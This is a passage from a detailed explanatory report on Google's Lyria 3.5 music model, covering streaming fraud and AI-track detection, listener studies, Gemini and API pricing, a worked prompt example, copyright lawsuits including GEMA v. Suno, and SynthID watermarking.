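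The fraud works because streaming services generally pay for music out of a shared pool, according to how often each track is played. A fraudster uploads tracks and has bots play them. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so it is safer to spread the plays over thousands of songs, which AI can make cheaply. Google estimates that Flow Music's $48 plan covers about 6,000 songs a month. Wendel lists Suno, Udio and Riffusion (the project Flow Music grew out of) among the generators whose music Deezer can detect.

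Bots stream songs regardless of whether they are safe or strange. Most AI tracks on Deezer, bland or odd, probably go unnoticed because hardly anyone hears them.

Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from its royalty payments and AI-generated tracks from its recommendations. By August 2026, it had removed more than 42 million tracks from recommendations. In July, it announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months, according to Belfiore. In October, it promised to add a setting before the end of the year that lets users exclude AI music from search results.

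### What people have in their playlists

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which Deezer published in November, gives better support for Pearl's first complaint. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, including 6,672 who use music streaming. Of the streaming users, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and found at least one fully AI-generated track in nearly 57% of them.

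The percentages describe two different groups, although Deezer's summary puts them side by side as if they described the same people. If the groups were alike, at least 74 + 57 − 100 = 31% of users would have an AI track without believing they did. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because people who switch services may collect more music than others or have different tastes.

One track is also a low bar for a large library. If someone has saved 1,000 songs, and each has a 0.1% chance of being AI-generated, the chance of at least one is

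1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

About one AI song in every 1,200 saved songs would be enough to reach 57%. AI music could therefore be in most people's libraries and still be a tiny part of what they listen to. Some of those people will also have saved an AI song knowingly.

Many listeners share Pearl's worry about blandness. In the survey, 54% said AI would lead to more low-quality, generic-sounding music on streaming platforms, up three percentage points from 2025. But 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings because it licenses its detection software to other companies, but its upload and streaming figures are more informative than impressions from a few playlists.

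### Can listeners recognize AI music?

Deezer's best-known figure on this question comes from its first survey with Ipsos, in November 2025, in which people heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% could not tell the difference. That is worse than random guessing. Someone who labels each song by tossing a coin gets all three right 12.5% of the time, and someone who only has to pick out the human song succeeds a third of the time. The AI songs may have been unusually convincing, or Ipsos may have counted "don't know" as a failure. Either way, the test does not show that 97% of people would be fooled by AI music in general.

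Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They used AI songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, and recordings by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song, and could choose either song as the AI one or answer "both", "neither" or "cannot say".

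Two of the four pairs were random, so a metal song might be paired with a pop song. The other two matched songs of the same genre that software had rated as very similar. A fifth pair, included to test attention, set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against a song whose first line states that it is not human. The researchers kept the 308 participants who knew and correctly identified the Beethoven and had not heard any of the other songs before.

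| Answers that chose one song as AI | Correct |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 60% |
| Random pairs | 53% |
| Similar pairs | 66% |
| Similar pairs, songs with lyrics only | 75% |

Results for random pairs were no better than chance. Similar pairs were easier, probably because when two rock songs sound much alike, there are fewer distractions and the remaining differences are more likely to come from how the music was made.

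These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which the participant did not choose between the songs. Participants chose correctly in 60% of the remaining answers, so only about 34% of all answers were correct. AI music is even harder to detect when streaming, since playlists rarely present songs in matched pairs and nobody asks the listener to look for AI. On this evidence, Pearl is right that AI music is hard to notice.

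Participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who had played for less than a year, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. That would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 78%. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Years of formal music education did not help in the same way, but many participants had both kinds of experience, so the effects are difficult to separate.

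When participants explained their choices, they mentioned vocals most often, followed by lyrics. They often described songs as artificial, generic or robotic. Figueiredo and colleagues found that people who focused on vocals and technical details were more likely to identify the AI song.

Such listeners could use a mispronunciation like "Cathy-drull" as a clue. If Google does improve its models' pronunciation, the songs will contain fewer of these clues and be harder to recognize. The study included no music from Lyria, and its newest songs were more than a year old when Lyria 3.5 came out, so listeners might already do worse with current models. Language may also have affected the results, since 73% of those who gave their details were Portuguese speakers and the songs with lyrics were in English.

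Software identifies AI music much better than people do, at least when it was trained on similar music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) tested detectors on songs from ten generators, and a detector from Deezer reached a balanced accuracy of 97.6%, which is the average of the share of AI tracks it caught and the share of human tracks it correctly left alone. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would label 2,400 of every 100,000 human recordings as AI. A commercial detector from Resemble AI wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human recordings, and one from Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of the AI tracks.

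## Lyria 3.5 in Gemini and for developers, September to November 2026

In July, people had to sign up for Flow Music to try Lyria 3.5, as Pearl did. On 4 September, Google brought the model to the Gemini app and, through the Gemini API, to developers. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google's Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API* (2026).

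### What changed in the Gemini app

Google made Lyria 3.5 available to "all users globally" on the web and in the mobile app. Google DeepMind specifies on the product page that this means adults in countries where Google offers the Gemini app. Google mentioned no subscription requirement, whereas in March it had given the longer tracks of Lyria 3 Pro to paying subscribers first.

The app also gained controls that let users select or describe a genre, choose between vocals and an instrumental, and ask for a short track or a longer one of up to three minutes. Users can also pick a track from a gallery of templates and change its details. Google suggests using templates for anything from background music to birthday songs, and mentions jingles and ringtones as other uses for the model.

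People could already ask for most of this in a prompt, so the controls mainly help those who don't know what to ask for. Someone who wants music for a holiday video may not think to write "instrumental only" and may get vocals that compete with the narration.

Users can still type prompts. For the app, Google DeepMind suggests describing the tempo in words, such as "slow ballad", while Google's developer guide also recommends giving the beats per minute. Users can paste in their own lyrics with section tags. Each track comes with cover art made by Nano Banana.

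### Limits in Gemini and Google Vids

Since 17 May, Google has limited music generation on personal accounts by computing power used instead of number of tracks. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, and music uses it up faster than ordinary chat. In April, Google allowed 10 thirty-second tracks a day without a subscription, 20 with AI Plus, 50 with AI Pro and 100 with AI Ultra.

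AI Plus subscribers get twice the standard allowance, AI Pro subscribers get four times, and AI Ultra subscribers get 20 or 80 times, depending on the subscription. Users can't tell from these multiples how many songs to expect, because images, videos and long conversations draw on the same allowance.

Work accounts have clearer limits. In August, depending on the employer's plan, Google allowed 5 to 50 full-length tracks and 10 to 100 thirty-second tracks a day. Those limits were in place before Lyria 3.5 came to the app, and Google warns that limits may change without notice.

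Google also lists Google Vids as a place to use Lyria 3.5. According to PPC Land, Vids had offered Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers since April, and the September release removed "the subscription gate". That is true of the Gemini app, but Google didn't say in its announcement whether people can use Lyria 3.5 in Vids without paying.

### What developers pay

Developers can try Lyria 3.5 in Google AI Studio, a website for testing Google's models, or build it into their own products through the API. It costs $0.08 per song through the API, with no free tier, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. In August, Google charged the same for Lyria 3 Pro and $0.04 for a 30-second clip from Lyria 3 Clip. Google described AI Studio as free, but did not specify whether this covers models without a free tier.

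A song costs eight cents regardless of its length, which works out to eight cents per minute for a one-minute song and about 2.7 cents per minute for a three-minute song.

Flow Music is much cheaper than the API for someone making songs for personal use. Google estimates that a song costs about one cent on the Starter plan, an eighth of the API price. But a company that wants to offer songs inside its own app needs the API. A greeting card company that made one birthday song for each of 1,000 customers would pay $80, or $240 if it made three versions for each customer to choose from.

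That company could not get a discount by waiting longer for the results. On several other models, Google charges half price for batch requests, which it processes when it has spare capacity, but Google DeepMind lists batch processing as unsupported for Lyria 3.5.

Google has described Lyria 3.5's release status inconsistently. The model page from early September labels it a preview, and Google warns that preview models may change and have tighter limits on how often developers can use them. But Google lists it as "generally available" from 3 September in release notes that run to mid-October. PPC Land reported in September that the notes described it as a public preview, so Google probably changed the label later.

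### What the model accepts and returns

A developer sends a text prompt and can add up to ten images. In one of Google's examples, the developer provides a photo of a desert sunset and asks for an ambient track inspired by its mood and colors. The prompt can contain up to 131,072 tokens (the short pieces a model divides text into), roughly the length of a novel.

The model returns the lyrics or song structure separately from the audio, so an app could display them while the music plays. The audio is MP3 by default.

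Google says developers can also request WAV, which is better for editing. However, its sample code for this requests "audio" without specifying WAV, and the model page lists MP3 as the only audio format. Developers who need WAV should check the format of the file they receive.

Lyria 3.5 writes lyrics in the language of the prompt, so Google advises writing the prompt in French to get French lyrics. The rule may not be strict, since Google DeepMind's examples include an English prompt for a "Hindi singer songwriter".

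Developers can supply their own lyrics, marked with section tags. Google recommends keeping the lyrics clearly separate from the musical instructions, presumably so that the model doesn't sing the instructions. Developers can also use timestamps to specify when a section begins or an instrument enters.

### How the model plans a song

If a prompt specifies only a song about a road trip, Lyria 3.5 has to determine before generating any audio whether the song has a bridge and how often the chorus repeats. Google doesn't explain how the model does this. Google DeepMind lists "thinking" as unsupported, which probably means developers cannot adjust or read the model's reasoning the way they can with some Gemini models.

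PPC Land also reports, citing Google's documentation, that an internal rewriter changes the prompt before the model uses it. Google's guide, as it stood on 7 September, does not mention a rewriter. If there is one, it might change Pearl's description of Black Midi even if the description were sent directly to the API instead of through Producer.

The returned text could help a developer work out why a song doesn't match its prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a bridge and the song has none. If the returned structure also lacks a bridge, the model probably left it out of the plan. If the structure includes one, the error more likely occurred when the model turned the plan into sound. This assumes that the text reflects the plan, which Google does not confirm.

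### A one-minute song at 96 BPM

Suppose a songwriter wants a one-minute song at 96 BPM in 4/4 time, which has four beats in each bar. The length of a bar is

4 × 60 / 96 = 2.5 seconds

One minute therefore holds 24 bars, which she divides into four sections:

| Section | Bars | Length | Starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 4 | 10 s | 0:00 |
| Verse | 8 | 20 s | 0:10 |
| Chorus | 8 | 20 s | 0:30 |
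| Outro | 4 | 10 s | 0:50 |

Google's sample timetable uses the same start times but gives no tempo. In 4/4, ten seconds contains a whole number of bars only if the tempo is a multiple of 24 BPM, such as 72, 96 or 120. At 85 BPM, the tempo of Google's sample hip-hop prompt, ten seconds is about three and a half bars, so the verse would have to start in the middle of a bar or at a different time from its timestamp.

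The songwriter also has to fit her words into the sections. If the verse has four lines, each gets two bars, or five seconds. A line of eight syllables, sung at two syllables per beat, takes one bar and leaves the other for the singer to breathe. The singer could hold some notes longer, but a line of 20 syllables would sound rushed.

Her prompt could look like this:

```
An indie pop song in D major at 96 BPM, in 4/4 time.
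Length: 1 minute. Acoustic guitar, electric bass, light drums
and a warm female voice. Tired but hopeful.
```

TIMING
[0:00 - 0:10] Intro, 4 bars: acoustic guitar alone.
[0:10 - 0:30] Verse, 8 bars: add bass and soft drums.
              Sing the verse below.
[0:30 - 0:50] Chorus, 8 bars: full band with vocal harmonies.
              Sing the chorus below.
[0:50 - 1:00] Outro, 4 bars: guitar alone, no singing.

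LYRICS
[Verse]
The last train left an hour ago,
The platform lights are burning low,
I count the windows down the line,
And none of them is ever mine.

[Chorus]
So I walk home, walk home, walk home,
With one song ringing in my bones,
Walk home, walk home, the night is wide,
And morning's on the other side.
```

The model may not follow all of this exactly. Even a small error in tempo makes the timestamps and bar counts conflict. At 94 BPM, a bar lasts 2.55 seconds, so 12 bars take 30.6 seconds and the chorus arrives about one beat late. To start the chorus at 0:30, the model would have to cut the verse short.

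The total length is also uncertain. Google promises "fine-grained duration and structural control" in its release notes, but the developer guide says only that a prompt can influence the exact duration. The song might run past the one-minute mark because the last guitar chord rings on or the model adds another chorus.

The prompt also specifies the time signature and the number of bars, which Google's advice doesn't mention. Google recommends specifying the tempo, key, structure and length. The model will probably use 4/4 anyway because most pop songs do, so a request for seven beats in a bar would be a harder test.

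The model might also mishandle the lyrics, for example by repeating a line to fill a gap or having the singer hum through the outro. Google's examples use timestamps or complete lyrics but never both in one prompt, so it isn't clear how well the model handles the combination.

The songwriter can check the timing by counting beats. She should hear 16 before the verse and 48 before the chorus. If the counts are right but the chorus starts at 0:31, the tempo is slightly slow. If the chorus starts at 0:30 after only 44 beats, the tempo is too slow and the model has left out a bar.

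Google's guide doesn't support PPC Land's suggestion that timestamps let the music "land on a cut rather than near it" in a video. At 25 frames a second, a chorus that starts 0.6 seconds late misses the cut by 15 frames, which viewers may well notice. A video editor would still have to move or trim the track.

### Changing a song after the model makes it

If the songwriter likes everything except the outro, she cannot use the API to change only that part. Generation is single-turn, so if she rewrites the instruction for the last ten seconds and resends the prompt, the verse may change too.

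She could generate several versions and join the best parts in a DAW. The timetable would help, since the chorus should start at the same point in each. But the versions may differ in tempo and will probably have different melodies, so the join could be obvious.

In Flow Music, she could replace the outro and keep the rest. *谷歌发布Lyria 3.5 AI音乐生成模型 聚焦人声与创作控制* (易, 2026) reports that users can also change instruments or adjust the beat without disrupting the song's structure. Flow Music and the API offer the same model, but developers who want these functions in their own apps have to build them or find other software that has them.

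The Gemini app falls somewhere between the two. A user can ask for a change in the same conversation, and Gemini can presumably write a new prompt that includes it. But if the app uses the same single-turn process, the result will be a new song rather than an edit of the old one.

Google suggests testing prompts on Lyria 3 Clip, which is faster, before generating a full song. At the August price, ten clips cost $0.40 and ten full songs cost $0.80. The songwriter can use a clip to check whether "warm female voice" and "light drums" produce the right sound, but not to test her timetable, because clips always last 30 seconds and would end just as her chorus should begin. Clips also come from an older model, so Lyria 3.5 may not produce something similar to a clip she likes.

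### The place of Lyria 3.5 in the Lyria line

Lyria 3.5 replaced Lyria 3 Pro as the model Google recommends to developers for full songs. It has the same price and has taken Lyria 3 Pro's place beside Lyria 3 Clip in the guide.

Just before the release, Google seems to have considered offering two new models, Lyria 3.5 Clip and Lyria 3.5 Pro. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google added documentation pages for both on the evening of 3 September. By the next morning, Google had replaced them with a single page for Lyria 3.5. The developer guide still calls the full-song model "the Pro model" in several places, which suggests that Lyria 3.5 is Lyria 3.5 Pro renamed. Google has not explained why it dropped the new clip model. Developers now have Lyria 3.5 for full songs and an older model for clips.

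Google's release notes give a sampling rate of 48 kHz for the Lyria 3 models and 44.1 kHz for Lyria 3.5. The difference may be an error in the notes, because Google gives 44.1 kHz for Lyria 3 elsewhere in its documentation.

Google and the press also give different song lengths for Lyria 3.5:

| Where | Stated length |
|---|---|
| Google's developer guide | "A couple of minutes", adjustable in the prompt |
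| Gemini product page | Up to 3 minutes |
| Google DeepMind's Lyria page | 60 seconds to 3 minutes |
| 易's article | 30 seconds to 3 minutes |

"A couple of minutes" probably describes a typical song, while three minutes is the maximum. Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* had already given a limit of about three minutes for Lyria 3 Pro, so Lyria 3.5 doesn't make longer songs.

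The minimum length is less certain. Google DeepMind mentions 60 seconds as an example of a short clip, not as a limit. The 30 seconds in 易's article could be the actual minimum or come from the shorter tracks that earlier Lyria models made. Google doesn't specify how long a "short" track in the Gemini app is, or whether Lyria 3.5 makes it. A developer who needs exactly 30 seconds can use Lyria 3 Clip.

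In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Lyria* page described Lyria as the company's "most advanced music generation model" and Lyria 3.5 as the latest version. The page also listed Lyria RealTime and Magenta RealTime, which Lyria 3.5 did not replace.

Google DeepMind says there only that it is still improving "key capabilities" and that users should check each track carefully. It does not describe the new model's weaknesses in any detail. The developer guide is more useful because it at least warns that lengths are approximate and that results vary.

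The page lists the developers of Lyria 2 and Lyria 3 but has no separate list for Lyria 3.5. The names under Lyria 3 include Hayk Martiros, who created Riffusion with Forsgren. The missing list might mean that Lyria 3.5 is an update by much the same team, or just that Google DeepMind hasn't revised the credits.

Google does not appear to have released a newer Lyria model by early December. Its developer release notes list none up to 13 October, and Google DeepMind still called Lyria 3.5 its newest music model in late November.

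## Training data, copyright and watermarking

Google has not named any of the recordings it used to train Lyria 3.5, and its July announcement did not mention training. Its fullest public explanation is still from May, when Forsgren said of Lyria 3 Pro that Google had the right to use the training material under terms of service, partner agreements and the law.

The three grounds are YouTube's terms of service, which everyone who uploads a video accepts; partner agreements, which are contracts with companies such as labels and distributors; and "the law," which presumably includes fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Google has not said how much of the training data falls under each, so the sentence would be true whether most of the data came from negotiated licenses or hardly any did.

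Some coverage has described Lyria's training data as licensed. Google's wording fits that description if "licensed" means that musicians gave Google a license by uploading their songs, as Google has since argued in court. It doesn't support the stricter meaning, that musicians or labels agreed to AI training in return for payment.

### The musicians' lawsuit

Ten independent musicians and the company behind the R&B group Attack the Sound sued Google in federal court in Illinois on 6 March 2026. The musicians include the New York singer-songwriter Sam Kogon, the composer Magnus Fiennes, the father-and-son duo Stan and James Burjek, and four members of the Chicago band Directrix. All the plaintiffs but Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. The plaintiffs want the court to let them represent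 other musicians in a class action.

They mainly claim that Google copied their recordings, compositions and lyrics to train Lyria 3. They also accuse Google of removing data that identifies a recording's owner, bypassing technical protections, and misleading the public into thinking that artists endorse its songs. Under an Illinois privacy law, they claim that Google extracted "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a person by voice.

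In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), the musicians' lawyers allege that Google copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". The two numbers come from separate Google papers, both published before the first Lyria:

| Paper | Clips | Total length | Average clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan (2022), a model that links music with text | About 44 million | Nearly 370,000 hours | 30 seconds |
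| MusicLM (2023), a music generator | 5 million | 280,000 hours | 3.4 minutes |

The 280,000 hours are therefore not the total length of the 44 million clips, though the two collections may overlap. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) describes the 280,000 hours as "the artists' music", but that is 32 years of continuous sound, far more than eleven plaintiffs could have recorded.

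Neither paper shows what Google used to train Lyria, but the MuLan paper shows that its researchers collected about 50 million internet music videos for an earlier project. The lawyers say neither paper mentions a license, and they cite a January 2024 *Billboard* report in which four sources said Google had trained on major-label recordings before approaching the labels about a deal. This makes it more plausible that Google trained Lyria on music from YouTube, but it doesn't connect the model to any song by these musicians.

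The lawyers' comparison with Magenta RealTime is weaker. Google trained that model on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music, and it can't match Lyria 3's singing. The lawyers attribute the difference to copyrighted recordings. But Magenta RealTime is also a small model that has to generate music in real time, and instrumental training data would limit its singing whether or not the data was licensed.

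### Google's motion to dismiss

Google (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case on 8 June. In ruling on such a request, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Google could therefore argue that a license covers the alleged training without admitting that the training took place. It also called the case an "unsupported hypothesis that Google trained on their specific works", which stops short of denying that it did.

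Google's lead argument is that each musician, by accepting YouTube's terms, let YouTube and its affiliates copy the uploaded songs and make new works from them, anywhere in the world and without paying royalties. Google counts as an affiliate because both companies belong to Alphabet. A company doesn't infringe copyright by copying a song it has a license to copy.

Much depends on what that license allows. The older versions that Google quotes allow use "in connection with" the business of YouTube and its affiliates, which Google reads as covering its business in general. The musicians could reply that someone who uploads a song for people to hear on YouTube has not agreed to let Google build a competing product. Google cites a 2022 decision in which a New York court dismissed copyright claims because of the same license, but that case was not about training AI.

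Whether Google has a license also depends on who uploaded the song. Google says these musicians uploaded their own files. A fan who posts someone else's song cannot license it to Google, and a distributor may deliver music to YouTube under a separate contract. If the court approved a class action, Google might need a different defense for each group of recordings.

The musicians also suggest that Google trained on the files behind Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of copyrighted music. Rights holders supplied the more than 50 million reference files in its database so that YouTube could protect their work. Their lawyers make this claim about training "on information and belief", meaning they suspect it but have not shown it. If they are right, the contracts for those files could matter more than the terms ordinary uploaders accept.

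Google has separate answers to many of the other claims:

- **No copied song.** The musicians have not identified any Lyria output that infringes their work, so Google says they cannot show harm from the removal of ownership data.
- **Registration.** US law requires a registered copyright before most infringement suits. Google says Michael Mell and the members of Directrix had not completed theirs.
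- **Technical protection.** Google says it had no need to break into YouTube, because the musicians gave it the files.
- **Responsibility for users.** In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a service is liable for its users' infringement. Google argues that it never encouraged users to infringe.

Google concedes that the YouTube license doesn't cover the voiceprint claim, which falls under an Illinois law requiring a specific written release. It instead argues that federal copyright law overrides the claim, and that the musicians have not identified any step in which it isolated their voices. The musicians' lawyers quote a ProducerAI privacy notice that mentions voiceprints, but the cited passage is about the product's voice features and does not show how Google trained Lyria.

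Google also argues that an open model with Lyria's architecture contains no trace of voiceprints. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* identifies that model as Magenta RealTime. Magenta RealTime is questionable evidence about Lyria 3, the model in dispute, because Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion instead of predicting tokens.

An earlier case suggests that the lack of a link to particular songs could matter. In September 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed claims about ten Google AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She let other infringement claims proceed. The Illinois court doesn't have to follow her ruling, and the musicians can point out that only Google knows what is in the dataset.

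The musicians argue in their complaint that "if you want to use a musician's work, you ask, and you pay." Their formal reply to Google's motion appears to have received no press coverage, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. The suit predates Lyria 3.5 and doesn't mention it. But the musicians' lawyers allege that Google reuses its training copies from one Lyria model to the next, so a ruling on Lyria 3 could affect later versions.

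### The Munich ruling against Suno

On 31 July 2026, two days after Google released Lyria 3.5, a German court ruled largely in favor of GEMA in its case against Suno. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs and had copied them from YouTube by stream-ripping, or saving a stream as a permanent file. YouTube hides the address of each file behind a code that it changes often, and Suno got around this protection.

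GEMA's staff and lawyers then tried to get the songs back out. They gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no information about the melody. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) records how often they entered each prompt:

| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
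| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

GEMA picked the results that showed the copying most clearly. Suno argued that GEMA's prompts had provoked the similarity, and that the model contains only general statistical patterns. The court disagreed. It considered the prompts simple and open-ended, and concluded that the model had memorized the songs.

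A rough calculation shows why luck is a poor explanation, even with 176 attempts. Suppose a melody has 16 notes, and the singer could plausibly choose among three pitches for each. The number of possible melodies is

3^16 = 43,046,721

so the chance of hitting a particular one in 176 random attempts is about 1 in 245,000. Real melodies are more predictable than this, and the lyrics suggest some of the rhythm. A song can also infringe without matching every note. But these points would have to make a match vastly more likely before chance became a good explanation.

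The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard detail but keep enough to rebuild a recognizable picture or song. On this view, a model can contain a copy even though nobody could find an audio file inside it. A British court had taken the opposite view when the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI.

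Suno also relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court held that the exception covers copies needed for the analysis but not songs that remain in the finished model, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains.

Unusually, the court applied US law to training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defense. It distinguished two US decisions in favor of AI developers, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the models' output closely reproduced their works. In the Munich case, simple prompts had produced recognizable songs that could compete with the originals.

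The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the US, storing them in its models in Germany, and offering those models to German users. Each violation could cost Suno up to €250,000. The court also found that Suno owes damages, but this finding covers only what Suno did in Germany with four of the six works. The court did not set an amount.

The judgment isn't final. Suno said it would explore all options, including an appeal, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*, but no appeal appears to have become public by early December. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each of the main orders if it puts up €150,000 as security, which would protect Suno if a higher court reversed the ruling.

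### Could the ruling affect Google?

The ruling binds only Suno, but parts of its reasoning could apply to any company that offers a music generator in Germany. Other parts depend on facts that nobody has shown to be true of Lyria.

| The court's finding | What it rested on | Position of Lyria |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the US infringed copyright | Suno accepted that it had used the songs and ripped them from YouTube | Google has not named its recordings, owns YouTube and claims a license |
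| The model contains the songs | Simple prompts reproduced them | No comparable result is public |
| The provider is responsible for the output, not the user | The model, rather than the prompt, determined the melody | Could apply if Lyria reproduced a protected song |
| Storing the model in Germany is copying | Suno's model was on servers there | Depends on memorized songs and on where Google keeps the model |
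| A German court can rule on training abroad | A special rule for collecting societies | GEMA could use it, but the musicians in Illinois could not |

Running all 338 prompts from GEMA's test on Lyria 3.5 would cost about $27 at eight cents a song, although Google's lyrics filter might reject them. A negative result would not prove that the model had memorized no songs, because a filter can hide a memorized song without removing it from the model. GEMA made the same objection to the safeguards that Suno said it had added.

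The Hungarian publisher Like Company has brought a copyright case against Google over Gemini's training and answers. The EU's Court of Justice is due to consider memorization and the copyright exception for data mining. Its decision would guide courts across the EU, including in any future case about Lyria.

### Other cases against Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio have settled with some record companies but still face lawsuits from others. Universal and Warner settled with Udio and agreed to build licensed AI music platforms. Warner also settled with Suno. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in July, according to Music Business Worldwide. Sony filed a new suit against Udio on 20 July that names more than 30,000 recordings. The court had refused to let Sony expand its first case, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

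A Massachusetts court allowed a stream-ripping claim against Suno to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). The court decided only that the allegations were plausible. The same claim would be hard to make against Google, which doesn't need to rip files from a site it runs.

More recent suits focus on artists' identities. In September, the country musician Jason Isbell and others filed a proposed class action against Suno (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). In November, the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights sued Suno separately in California over the artists' voices, images and likenesses (Law360, *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*).

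Disputes can arise even when music is licensed. Bristows notes that in June the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over their AI deals, alleging that the labels had neither informed nor paid the musicians who played on the recordings. If Google's partner agreements are with labels, a similar dispute could arise over Lyria.

### Filters on prompts and songs

Google tries to stop Lyria from imitating artists or reproducing existing songs. Its filters block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics, according to The Next Web. When Google launched Lyria 3 in the Gemini app, Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that the app treats an artist's name as broad inspiration and makes a song with a similar style or mood. They also said Google checks the output against existing content.

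The rules on artists seem to separate style from voice. Someone who asks for a song in the style of a famous singer may get the genre and mood, but a request for the singer's voice should fail. This roughly follows the law, since copyright doesn't protect a general style, but many US states give people some control over the commercial use of their voices. Google has not published the exact rule, and the line is hard to draw because a prompt can describe a voice in detail without naming anyone, much as Pearl described Black Midi.

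The musicians in Illinois also object to the treatment of artists' names, which they say lets users benefit from an artist's identity without the artist's consent. Google argues in its defense that a company that filters its output and runs Content ID can hardly have intended to help people infringe copyright.

The two filters only partly match the Munich case, although The Next Web wrote that they describe it "almost exactly". GEMA sued over compositions, not singers' voices, and the lyrics in the test came from GEMA's own prompts. A lyrics filter might have blocked those prompts, but it would not recognize a famous melody with new words.

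The check on finished songs is more relevant to that problem, but Google has not explained how it works. Software can find copies of a recording by comparing "fingerprints", such as the pattern of the loudest frequencies over time. This works well if the output contains part of the original recording, but a new performance of the same tune, with a different singer, key and tempo, has a different fingerprint. To detect it, the software has to compare the melodies, and someone has to decide how much similarity is too much. A strict limit would block many pop songs that share a few notes with another song without copying it.

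Yawili and Hamed Torres acknowledged that the approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report songs that violate their rights. Google has not published how often the filters miss a copy or block an original song.

### How SynthID marks a song

Every Lyria track carries SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark. Google DeepMind outlined the method when it announced the first Lyria in 2023. The system converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, adds the watermark to the picture, and converts it back into sound. A detector can then check audio for the watermark.

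Google has not published the details for audio, but a simpler method shows how a mark can be too quiet to hear and still be detectable. The system creates a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, multiplies it by a small number, and adds it to the recording. To check a file, the detector multiplies each number in the recording by the matching number in the pattern and takes the average:

score = average of (sound × pattern)

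Ordinary music is unrelated to the secret pattern, so the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. If the recording contains the pattern at a strength of 0.001, the products average about 0.001.

Suppose the music itself has a typical strength of 0.1, a hundred times that of the mark. The average then varies by chance by about 0.1 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, so a longer excerpt is easier to identify. In one second of sound, *n* is 44,100 and the chance variation is 0.00048, so the mark is only 2.1 times as large as the variation. In 30 seconds, the variation falls to 0.000087 and the mark is 11.5 times as large, which is almost impossible to get by accident.

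This simple version would fail if someone sped the song up slightly, because the pattern would no longer line up. Google DeepMind says SynthID is designed to survive speed changes, added noise and MP3 compression, so its method must be more sophisticated. The company also says the detector can find the watermark in separate parts of a track, which would help when a producer has combined a generated chorus with recorded verses.

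There is little independent evidence for these claims. Academic researchers have mostly tested audio watermarks whose code is public. They have generally found that good watermarks survive everyday changes such as compression, but none survives every kind of processing. SynthID is probably no exception. Google does not appear to have published error rates for audio, which outsiders would need to judge how far to trust a result.

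Users can upload a file to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. The musicians' lawyers object that listeners don't hear the watermark and may never think to check. A user can export a song from Flow Music as an ordinary audio file and release it on a streaming service under their own name. Listeners there won't be told that AI made the song unless the service looks for the SynthID watermark or labels the song in some other way.

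Finding the mark is good evidence that at least part of the audio came from Google's AI. If the detector finds nothing, the song could still come from Suno or another generator that doesn't use SynthID, or processing may have damaged the mark. Detectors like Deezer's can cover several companies' models because they don't depend on a deliberately added mark.

A positive SynthID result also does not show whether Google trained the model lawfully. SynthID marks the finished audio and does not record which songs the model learned from or whether Google licensed them. Google's training records would be far more useful to the musicians in Illinois.

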